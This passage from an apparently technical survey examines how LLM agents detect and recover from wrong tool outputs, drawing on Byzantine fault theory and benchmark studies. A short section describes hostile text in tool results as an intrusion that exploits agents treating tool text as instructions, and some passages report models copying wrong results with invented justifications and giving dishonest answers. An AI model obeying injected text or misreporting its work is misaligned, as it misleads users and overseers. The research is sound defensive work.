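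*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) shows the problem in a working service called GURI, which applies medical rules to data and reports whether a rule passed, failed, produced a warning or did not apply. The researchers could generate inputs that produced different results, but they didn't know the right result for a random input. They suggest comparing versions of the service, comparing it with a reference implementation, checking known relations between inputs and outputs, or asking a language model. Each method replaces the missing answer with another source that can be wrong.

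There may be no single right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of a single true oracle unreasonable, because engineers and users may disagree about whether a program's behaviour is correct. For example, an accountant who wants prices before tax may judge an output differently from an agent that needs the full price.

Experiments on agents usually avoid the problem. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the program that injects faults changes a correct value while keeping its type, so the experimenters know the right answer. An agent at work doesn't have the correct value to compare against. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later calls can reveal the true state in time, reveal it only after the wrong value has influenced the agent's actions, or never reveal it. In the workshop, the supplier's web page would have shown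 the right price before the order, and the invoice showed it afterwards. A tester can wait for the invoice to check the price, but the agent has to decide whether to buy before the invoice arrives.

It is often a person who notices that a valid output is wrong. In Wu's system, a human looking at the output found roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures, while most automated checks continued to report no problems.

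### Value failure, specification failure or neither

A precise classification needs two sets. Let S(r, w) be the outputs that a tool's specification permits for request r when the world is in state w. Let F(r, w) be the outputs that serve the purpose its makers had in mind. For an output o delivered on time:

- If o is outside S, the tool has a value failure.
- If o is inside S but outside F, the tool has a specification failure.
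- If o is inside both, the tool has not failed, even if the agent needed something else.

An output can also lie outside S but inside F, as when a tool returns a price before tax, as its makers intended, but its description promises a price with tax. This is still a value failure by Cristian's definition, although the fix is to correct the description. If the description is too vague to determine whether o is in S, the agent can't classify the output until somebody establishes what the tool is for.

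| Output | Value failure | Specification failure | Not a failure of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price without tax or in francs | The description promises tax included, or euros | The description is silent, and the makers meant the full price in euros | The description states the tax rule and currency, and the makers intended them |
| Price that was right last week | The description promises the current price | The description is silent about age, and the makers meant the current price | The price is within a stated age limit that suits the tool's purpose |
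| Price of a gasket | The agent asked about a filter | The description calls the number a filter's, against the makers' intention | The agent sent the gasket's number by mistake |
| False claim on a web page | The browser tool altered the page | The makers meant the tool to verify claims but did not say so | The browser tool delivered the page as served |
| "Not found" page with status 200 | The website, which sent the wrong code | None | The browser tool, if it only passes on pages |
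| Bot check with status 200 | The tool promises the product page | The description promises only "content", and the makers meant the product page | The tool promises only what the site serves |
| Page with its end cut off | The tool promises the whole page | The description is silent about length, and the makers meant the whole page | The description states a limit that the makers intended |
| Part number invented by a model | The tool promises real part numbers | The tool promises only suggestions, and the makers meant real parts | The makers offer it openly as a source of unverified ideas |

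## Byzantine failures and tools that answer different callers differently

If two machines run the same price tool but hold different prices, one agent may get a price of 11.40 euros for a filter while another gets 13.10. Engineers often call this kind of failure Byzantine, but the word has two meanings.

In the wide sense, a Byzantine component may do anything. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use the term this way in *The Fault Detection Problem*, as another name for "general faults". In the narrow sense, which Avižienis and colleagues record, different users perceive the failure differently. A price tool that gives everyone the same outdated price is Byzantine only in the wide sense.

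Both meanings of "Byzantine" come from a story about generals who must reach a common decision even though some of them are traitors. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), the traitors can do anything, which gives the wide sense. The problem is hard because traitors can tell different generals different things, which gives the narrow sense. Lamport later explained that he used a story to attract attention. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed this after Jack Goldberg reminded him that Albanians living outside Albania might read the paper.

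### One traitor among three generals

The generals are camped around an enemy city and communicate by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Suppose there are two lieutenants, A and B, and the messages are unsigned, so a sender can claim anything. A receives the order "attack" from the commander, and B tells him that the commander said "retreat". This can happen in two ways:

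1. The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, but B is a traitor and misreports the order. By the second condition, A must attack.
2. The commander is a traitor who told A to attack and B to retreat. B is loyal and reports his order truthfully.

A receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, B must follow the order he received directly, so he retreats in the second case. The two loyal lieutenants then obey different orders, which violates the first condition. More messages don't help if the traitor keeps lying consistently.

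Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often mislead, and refer the reader to an earlier, rigorous proof. The same three researchers had introduced the problem in 1980, without the story about generals, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport writes in a note on that paper that engineers had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

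With k traitors, the group needs at least 3k + 1 generals. If 3k were enough, three generals could each simulate k generals and so reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. The same bound holds for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within, say, ten minutes of each other.

Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two correct values. If the commander sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants have the same set of values, so they make the same choice, retreating if there is no majority.

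Cristian's groups needed only 2k + 1 members to outvote k arbitrary failures, as long as all working members started from the same input. If the source of the input may send different members different things, the members must first agree on what it sent. Without signatures, this takes 3k + 1 participants, including the source.

Agreement on an input doesn't make it correct. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution only ensures that every processor uses the same value. A group of purchasing agents could follow the protocol perfectly and still agree on the wrong price for the filter, 11.40 euros.

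### What signatures change

Signatures limit how a traitor can lie. Suppose nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message without detection, and anyone can verify the signature. In the first case above, B can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he can't produce the commander's signature on it. In the second, A and B exchange their signed orders and see that the commander signed two conflicting ones, so they know he is the traitor and both apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating.

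With signed messages, three generals are enough to handle one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved for any number of generals and traitors. In his note on the 1980 paper, however, Lamport says that tolerating k faulty processors with signatures requires 2k + 1 processors. This stricter requirement probably reflects systems whose members go on to vote on a result, since most of the voters must then be working correctly.

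If the filter's supplier signed its price quotations, two agents with different quotations could prove that the supplier had issued both, but they still wouldn't know which price would appear on the invoice.

### Who the users are

An inconsistent failure needs at least two users, and when one agent calls one tool once, there is only one.

When a single agent calls a tool repeatedly, different machines may answer, so it is useful to treat each call as a separate observation. But the answers can also differ because the world changed between calls. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a working clock as it advances, so that one gets the old time and the other gets the new time. Similarly, if the supplier raises its price at noon, an agent that asks at 11:59 and again at 12:01 gets two different prices, both correct.

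The case of several agents sharing a tool fits the definition of a Byzantine failure directly. If the tool returns 11.40 euros to the purchasing agent and 13.10 to the bookkeeping agent, neither has reason to be suspicious until somebody compares the two figures.

An agent and a person viewing the same page are also two users, and they may see different versions of it. If the manager opens the supplier's page and sees 13.10, he may conclude that the model invented the 11.40, although the agent reported its page accurately. He may also approve an order because the page looks right to him, when the agent is working from a different version. To check what the agent read, he needs a saved copy of the reply it received.

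### Why callers get different answers

Some differences between callers are failures and others are intended. The last column of the table gives a way to test for each cause.

| Cause | Example | Is it a failure? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies out of step | One of two machines still has Friday's prices | Yes, if the tool promises current prices | Repeat the request several times within a minute |
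| Personalisation | A regular customer gets a discount after logging in | No, but an agent without the login gets the wrong price for the workshop | Use the same login |
| Location | The site shows francs to visitors from Switzerland | Usually not | Connect from the same country |
| Experiments on page versions | Half the visitors see prices with delivery included | Not if each version states what its price includes | Start several fresh sessions |
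| Different treatment of automated visitors | The site admits the manager's browser and refuses the agent's | Not of the site, if its owner intends this | Open the page by hand from the same network |
| Random output | A language model recommends a different filter each time | Only if the tool promises a fixed answer | Repeat the identical request |

Several causes can act at once, so a tester should change one condition at a time.

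### Stored copies and missing text

Agents often read web pages through a fetch tool, run by the model's vendor, that downloads the page and converts it to text. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested such tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. They put unique codes in pages on their own servers and logged every request, so they could tell a new download from a stored copy.

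In every completed trial, the tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question using a page fetched for another. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's tool began to give updated answers within about 30 minutes, while the other two gave outdated answers for a day or more. Even when OpenAI's tool had downloaded the new version, about 60 per cent of its follow-up answers were out of date. Google's tool downloaded the researchers' pages again for every question.

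Chen and colleagues also asked for public counters that only go up, such as the length of a blockchain, every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Four agents, each using a different vendor's tool, could therefore report four different values for the same address at the same moment, while a person with a browser sees the current one.

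Websites can state how long others may reuse a copy of a page, but the three tools that share copies largely ignored these limits. During the study, Anthropic's tool went from reusing pages marked "no-store" (until 15 October) to downloading them again for every question (from 17 October). However, it still answered from old copies of many live public pages with that mark.

The tools also cached errors. After the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's tool continued to report it as broken for the whole test, up to about 11 hours. An agent that retries after a few minutes may therefore get an old error for a site that now works.

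Even when an agent's copy of a page is new, it can differ from what a person sees. Many sites insert text with JavaScript, which runs in the visitor's browser, and none of the three tools tested for this returned such text. If the supplier's page loads its prices this way, the manager sees prices that the agent misses. xAI's tool also read only the first half megabyte of a page, and OpenAI's rejected four of eight file formats after downloading them.

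### Pages that treat automated visitors differently

Websites can often recognise an agent. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and human volunteers book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The researchers' own detector caught all seven agents, but the bot detection of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many websites, caught only one.

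Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) measured how websites treat automated visitors in *Beyond the Landing Page*. Between July and October 2026, they visited 2,000 popular sites with ordinary crawlers, which follow links by fixed rules, and with two agents controlled by a language model. On a subset of the sites, they compared the results with how 26 people browsed.

On the first page, sites refused all the automated visitors at similar rates, between 5 and 8 per cent. Among sites where a crawler controlling the Chromium browser through Playwright, a common automation program, reached at least six pages, its refusals rose from 0.2 per cent on the first page to 10.4 per cent on the next five. The language-model agents saw no such rise. A version of Playwright modified to avoid detection removed most of the crawler's rise, so how the browser is controlled seems to matter more than whether a model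 chooses the links.

Pages also treated visitors differently without refusing them. Hidden bot checks appeared on 17 to 24 per cent of the pages served to agents, compared with 2 to 11 per cent of those served to crawlers at the same addresses. When the researchers launched one agent's browser through Playwright, 44.8 per cent of pages had scripts that checked the computer's graphics hardware, compared with 1.3 per cent after a normal launch. The two runs also differed in how closely they imitated human behaviour, so the launch method may not explain the whole gap.

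An agent's own clicks also change what it receives. One agent, told to clear anything that blocked the page, explicitly accepted tracking 201 times and rejected it once. After a confirmed consent click, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains within ten seconds, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page. These effects may be larger in the European Union, where consent banners are more common than in the United States, where the crawls without a proxy took place.

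This is good evidence that sites treat some automated visitors differently. It doesn't show how often a site gives an agent a different price, because Sakib and colleagues measured refusals and tracking rather than the text of the pages.

### Hostile text in a tool result

A web page or document may contain text written to make an agent misbehave. Such text is a Byzantine fault in the wide sense, which allows any tool output, but it is one in the narrow sense only if some visitors receive it and others don't.

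Avižienis and colleagues call a fault malicious if somebody introduces it to alter how a system functions. They divide malicious faults into malicious logic, such as a virus, and intrusion attempts, which come from outside while the system is in use. Hostile text in a tool result is an intrusion attempt on the agent. The vulnerability it exploits is the agent's readiness to treat text from a tool as an instruction.

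This classification matters because the usual Byzantine defences assume that a message can deceive its receiver but can't change how the receiver works. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general always carries out his algorithm correctly, whatever the traitors tell him. An agent that follows hostile text no longer carries out its algorithm correctly, and outvoting the source afterwards may be too late. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes a fixed, known number of faulty members, while a compromise can spread from agent to agent.

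Lamport remarks in his note on the 1980 paper that signatures against random faults are much easier to build than signatures that must withstand an intelligent opponent. Even a secure signature proves only who wrote a text, so an agent still has to decide which sources may give it instructions.

### Where the 3k + 1 bound applies

The bound does not describe a pair like an agent and its price tool. Lamport and colleagues call the problem trivial for two generals, because a single lieutenant can obey the order he receives and has nobody to disagree with. For the workshop's agent, that solution means accepting the price of 11.40.

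Adding more tools doesn't create such a group. Four price tools don't exchange messages about each other's answers, and they don't need to, because the agent collects all the answers itself. So if there is one correct price, Cristian's 2k + 1 is enough. The same reasoning supports the 2f + 1 votes in *The Six Sigma Agent*, as long as one reliable program gives every model the same question and counts the answers.

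The bound is more relevant to agents that exchange messages with each other. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* studies agents that answer the same question and send their responses to their neighbours in a fixed network. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups like this often tolerate more malicious members than the bound allows. On a set of school mathematics problems, the groups maintained consensus with up to six of their seven members malicious (85.7 per cent).

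That result is consistent with the theorem, which rules out any method that guarantees agreement against every possible behaviour of the traitors. An experiment tests only particular behaviours. An agent can also solve a school mathematics problem by itself and ignore the others, but a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages. A filter's current price is more like the order, because an agent can't work it out by reasoning.

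### Comparing observations

As in the theory, users of any tool can discover an inconsistency only by comparing what they received. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov describe each participant's knowledge as the set of histories consistent with the messages it has seen. Every new message rules out some histories, and participants may have to combine their knowledge to detect a fault. Because a faulty participant can lie about what it saw, the others can rely on a report only if it comes with evidence, such as a signed message.

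A comparison may show that something is wrong without showing where. In one of their examples, two participants each send a third a number from 1 to 10, and the third reports the sum to a fourth. If the fourth receives 23, at least one of the other three is faulty, but it can't tell which. The manager who sees 13.10 where his agent reported 11.40 has a similar problem. The supplier's site, the fetch tool or the model could be responsible, or the price may have changed in between. A log that holds each raw reply with its time, login and location can rule out some of these explanations.

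### When messages between agents go wrong

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested how groups of agents cope when they receive different or damaged versions of the same information. The researchers used 100 tasks from online shopping, site administration, the forum Reddit, software repair and office work. They ran each task three times with each of three models and in each of three layouts:

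- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the decision.
- **Flat:** the same chain, with a second path that takes the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.

In the main experiment, the researchers either dropped the request to the worker or interfered with the evidence the worker sent on, by removing part of it, corrupting it, replacing it with an older message, delaying it past a deadline or dropping it entirely. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 took effect, and 80.2 per cent of the runs with those faults failed.

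Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 per cent were silent, meaning the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76.2 per cent when part of the evidence was missing, 26.3 per cent when the evidence was corrupted, and zero when the evidence was lost or missed its deadline. Some of these runs had the right answer. One, a Reddit task, counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message without three required pieces of evidence.

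Under faults, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential layout and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical. Much of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because the second path carried a copy of the evidence taken before the fault, and five of the six faults affected the evidence. When the fault occurred before the paths split, the flat layout's advantage was below 0.7 percentage points. Still, the layout mattered more than the model. Switching to the flat layout fixed 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failed runs in a matched comparison, while switching models fixed at most 4.5 per cent.

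The second path did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 per cent of matched sequential runs and 16.6 per cent of flat ones, probably because the deciding agent received two versions of the evidence but didn't reliably compare them.

In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first resent lost messages and suppressed duplicates. The second checked the evidence and fetched it again from the source if anything was missing or inconsistent. Of 106 failures without protection, the first kind prevented 67.9 per cent and the second prevented the remaining 32.1 per cent, with no overlap. A follow-up test combined the two and varied how far the corruption reached. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without and then with protection.

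| What the corruption reached | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| The first delivery of the evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first delivery and the repeat deliveries | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Recovery therefore required a path that the fault had not reached, so forwarding another copy of the corrupted evidence didn't help. The workshop's agent has the same problem if it uses a fetch tool to get the supplier's page again and receives the same stored copy. It would do better to get the total from the order tool before confirming the purchase, if that tool takes its prices directly from the supplier.

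## How often each failure occurs and whether agents notice it

The protection an agent needs against broken tools depends on how often each kind of failure occurs and how often the agent notices it. Researchers study how often failures occur using bug reports, and test whether agents notice them by breaking tools on purpose.

### Failures reported for MCP servers

Before building their fault injector, Iannillo and colleagues counted publicly reported failures. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 active repositories, each holding a server's code and the discussions about it. From each they took up to 200 recent issues, where users report problems, and pull requests, where programmers propose changes. After filtering, 57,240 threads remained, which GPT-4o sorted by failure mode and persistence. As a check, two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads, with high agreement.

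Most of the threads (42,411) did not describe a failure. The table shows the 13,824 that described one with a clear mode and persistence. "Intermittent" here means the failure comes and goes in bursts.

| Failure mode | What the client receives | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
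| Incorrect output | Valid form, wrong content | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Nothing | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A result that violates the schema or has the wrong type | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | A late result | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Valid form, slightly wrong content | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Total | | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 | 100% |

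Silent drops and delays make up less than a tenth of these reports. Iannillo and colleagues put the share of "silent content modes" at 19.1 per cent, but this figure includes invalid outputs:

1,889 incorrect outputs + 192 minor mistakes + 559 invalid outputs = 2,640, or 19.1 per cent of 13,824

Without the invalid outputs, which a schema check can catch, 2,081 reports remain. Wrong but valid outputs therefore account for about 15 per cent of the total.

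### Why bug reports miss unnoticed failures

These figures include a failure only if somebody noticed it, traced it to the server and reported it. An error message makes all of this easier, since it shows that something went wrong and provides text to copy into the report. When the price tool returns 11.40 euros, nothing in the output shows that the price is wrong. A manager who later finds 13.10 on the invoice may blame the model or the supplier and never write to the tool's programmer. Wrong but valid outputs are therefore probably more common than the reports suggest.

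It is less certain that their share of all failures is above 15 per cent, because people also leave many visible failures unreported. If a rate limit or a short outage goes away on the second attempt, hardly anyone opens an issue about it, which may be why only 104 of the 13,824 reports describe transient failures. Each report also counts once, however many calls the bug affected.

Iannillo and colleagues accept that public issues over-represent persistent, reproducible failures, so they call their mixture a stress profile and don't claim that it gives failure rates in operation. In its defence, they cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, in which 61.4 per cent were of the kind that recurs reliably. That is also a majority, but well below the 91.3 per cent of failures in their own data that were permanent.

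### Agents under the reported mixture of faults

Iannillo and colleagues then tested how this mixture of faults affects agents. Their program MCP-Injector can change, delay or withhold a server's replies. They used 25 multi-step tasks, each with a different server, and ran every task three times with each combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The conditions were no injector, an injector that passed everything on unchanged, and an injector that introduced faults drawn in the proportions given in the table.

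A minor mistake changed single characters in about 8 per cent of the words in a reply, and an incorrect output replaced about 35 per cent of the words. A delay lasted 30 seconds. Another language model scored each finished run five times, and the median was the run's score.

The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the fault injector inactive to 3.23 with faults. Unfinished runs counted as zero, but they explain little of the fall, because the score dropped from 8.26 to 3.53 among runs that finished in both conditions.

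This fall of 60 per cent is partly a result of the experiment's design. The injector drew a fault at the agent's first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to any tool. Most runs got a permanent fault at the start, so the agent often had no working tool. The best it could do was admit this, which the scoring didn't reward. One agent, in a task with Google Maps, explained that it couldn't use the search tool and offered to try another approach. It scored zero on every measure. Another agent converted units from memory without calling a tool, so no fault could affect it, and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The fall therefore reflects both how much the tasks depended on tools and how badly the agents coped.

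After a faulty reply, agents called a different tool in 57 per cent of cases, repeated the call in 21 per cent, and stopped using tools and answered in 22 per cent. The researchers read reasoning traces from the larger model in one framework and found none that distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. One run called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

Runs with permanently incorrect outputs contained 7.5 faulty calls on average, compared with 4.2 in runs with permanent error messages. Agents may have kept using the corrupted tools because they saw no error message, but the experiment did not measure whether they noticed the faults.

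#### Does a larger model help?

The two models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, belong to the same family and have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. For each run, Iannillo and colleagues calculated the proportion of the fault-free score that the agent kept under faults. They estimated that this proportion was 0.009 lower for the larger model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Agents kept only about 0.4 of their score overall, so this interval is consistent with the larger model doing either much better or much worse than the smaller one.

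The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1 per cent, against 95.6 for the smaller), but the interval for this difference includes zero, and about half of the gap was present without faults. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than this evidence supports. The experiment found no benefit from size but could easily have missed one. It is also a weak test of whether more capable models cope better, because the two models scored almost the same without faults (8.13 and 8.37).

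The framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost about 4.3 points under faults, and those built with the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the two, and only barely (p = 0.048). Agents built with that framework also made far more tool calls and so encountered more faults. Iannillo and colleagues call the result suggestive.

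### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues had already measured how often models notice tool errors in 2024, using their broken calculator. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, and the calculator returned a wrong result for each one. In a separate test, the models only had to accept or reject a result. Half of the results were correct, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

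| Model | Best result without a calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator | Accept or reject, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 92 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 62 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 92 |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than alone. Models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. They did better when they only had to judge whether the result was correct, and the larger models rejected most wrong results even for problems they couldn't solve themselves.

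When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, adding a one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent. The chance that a wrong answer from the tool was rejected depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far the number was from the correct one, and it dropped sharply for answers above a million.

A calculator is a favourable case for noticing, because the model can redo the sum, which it can't do with a supplier's price.

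Sun and colleagues also tested a setting where errors arise naturally. A simulated household robot used two tools, an object detector that names the things in a camera image and an action planner that suggests the next move. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the image and decided whether to accept each tool's output. The researchers scored these decisions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts both missed cases and wrong classifications. For the planner, the models scored 43 and 49 without help, and 60 and 65 with the best prompts. For the detector, they started at 68 and 60 and hardly improved.

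Besides trusting the object detector too much, the models rejected many of its outputs whose mistakes made no difference to the task. The data sets were small, with 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs.

### Errors with and without a message

The calculator experiment included no faults that produce an error message, so it could not compare them with silent ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tests both kinds in the same 24 tasks, which involve simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and travel booking. It uses four faults: a call times out, a tool disappears, a tool rejects a parameter as if it had been renamed, or a tool returns a wrong value of the right type. Only the first three produce an error message. To create a wrong value, the injector changes a number by 20 to 60 per cent, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

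Each fault occurs once, usually early in the task. The analysis covers the 1,694 of 1,920 trials in which the planned fault occurred or no fault was planned. A language model that didn't know which trials had faults read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its verdicts matched the researcher's in 85.9 per cent of the 92 trials that both judged.

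An agent counted as recovered if the services ended in exactly the same state as in a separate, fault-free run by the same model. This measure is noisy, since even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time.

| Fault | Trials | Treated as a problem | Recovered | Called the same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 26.8% (of 306 successful calls) | 63.3% | Not measured | 0.01 |
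| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed the three faults with an error message equally often, although these faults call for different responses. They noticed the wrong value much less often, at an estimated 58.8 per cent of agents. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 45.7 to 71.2 per cent. If the baseline 26.8 per cent of agents would have complained about a correct value anyway, the corruption alerted only about 44 per cent of those who would not have.

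Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. According to the paper, this is because no retry can restore a lost capability. Most of the repeated calls used different arguments, and fewer than 2 per cent of faulty trials contained three identical calls in a row.

#### Reasoning models

The trials used six models in three pairs, each from one model family. One model in each pair was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and the other was an ordinary "instruct" model. The table gives the percentages for faulty trials, with the reasoning model first in each pair. "Changed plan" means the agent's next action used a different tool or different arguments from the failed one.

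| Family | Noticed | Changed plan | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0 / 88.2 | 75.2 / 70.8 | 66.5 / 68.3 |
| DeepSeek | 78.6 / 82.5 | 74.6 / 65.9 | 38.9 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3 | 67.5 / 84.0 | 92.6 / 74.8 | 44.2 / 46.6 |

Across all pairs, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plan 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent may therefore try something else without saying that anything was wrong. This is reasonable after a timeout, but it doesn't protect the user from a wrong value.

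Three pairs of models are too few to establish how reasoning models behave in general, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The effect is clearest for Qwen3. The reasoning models had a thinking budget of only 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the calls never ran.

### Faults that pass and faults that persist

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) varies whether a fault persists as well as whether it produces an error message. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of the four resulting kinds of fault. A signaled fault returns an error message, such as "service temporarily unavailable" for a temporary fault or "tool permanently removed" for a persistent one. An unsignaled fault returns defective content, such as a reply that contradicts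 itself or breaks a physical law.

Only some tasks offer another tool that can do the same job. An agent recovers if it repeats the call when the fault is temporary, does the task another way, or stops when the task has become impossible. The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models when the prompt warned them that tools might fail. The unsignaled figures follow from the signaled ones and the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

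| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Signaled | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Unsignaled | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The gap between signaled and unsignaled faults averages 37 percentage points, but it is 54 points for temporary faults and only 21 for permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a floor effect, because agents already recover poorly from permanent faults when they get an error message. A permanent fault with a message is thus closer in difficulty to a temporary fault without one than to a temporary fault with one.

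Without the warning, agents rarely completed a task when a fault was unsignaled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of tasks without faults and about 6 per cent when a tool returned defective content once. With the warning, it completed 28 per cent of tasks with such a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71 per cent of tasks without faults, about 7 per cent with a fault and no warning, and 43 per cent with a fault and the warning.

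Not all of these unsignaled faults are valid but wrong outputs, and the same is true of MCP-Injector's silent faults. Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as "structurally compliant", but their list includes replies with required fields missing, which a schema check would catch.

They also compare model size with recovery across six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.9 percentage points and recovery by 4.9. They therefore state that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than success without faults. This result is compatible with the MCP-Injector experiment, which found no clear effect of size. However, the six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size, and the floor effect also limits how far recovery can vary.

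Later work on unsignaled faults has also found low success. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested four models on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with such faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that the models completed 10.9 per cent of the tasks, or 28.1 per cent with an added check on tool results. *Bench2Robust* (2026) added both kinds of fault to existing benchmarks, and performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

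### Signaled and unsignaled faults compared

The table brings together the direct comparisons, including the experiment on dishonest answers by Sethi and colleagues.

| Study | Measure | Signaled | Unsignaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Same end state as a fault-free run | 59.6% (timeout) | 60.4% |
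| Zhu and colleagues | Recovery from a temporary fault | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recovery from a permanent fault | 38.1% | 17.6% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | Up to 45.3% |

Agents handle unsignaled faults worse than signaled ones on every measure except the end state. This supports what Sun and colleagues found in 2024, and it holds for newer models and longer tasks. The size of the difference is hard to compare across studies because each defines faults and measures success differently.

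The end state is an exception mainly because it doesn't capture what the agent tells the user. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the injector corrupts only the reply and leaves the service's data intact. If the manager asks for the price of a filter and the agent reports a wrong one, the price tool and the order tool are in the same state as after a correct answer, so the trial counts as recovered. ToolMaze counts a recovery only if the agent responds to the fault in a specific way, so an agent that reads a defective result and carries on gets no credit.

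The studies also disagree about whether warnings help. Sun and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt did, but in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* an instruction to check each result left detection of wrong values at about 60 per cent. This may be because the instruction was a single line, tested on one pair of models, whereas the ToolMaze prompt lists what to look for and what to do next. It may also matter that ToolMaze's defects are often absurd, while a number that is off by 30 per cent can look normal.

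Many real errors are even subtler. The workshop's outdated price of 11.40 euros is 13 per cent below the true price, a smaller difference than the smallest change to a number in that experiment. An agent would probably notice this error less than 58.8 per cent of the time, but none of these studies measured that.

The studies' results should not be combined into a single risk figure. About 15 per cent of reported failures are wrong but valid outputs, and agents missed 41 per cent of the wrong values in one experiment. Multiplying these to conclude that 6 per cent of tool failures go unnoticed would combine a figure from reports of real bugs with one from trials that used artificial bugs.

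### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

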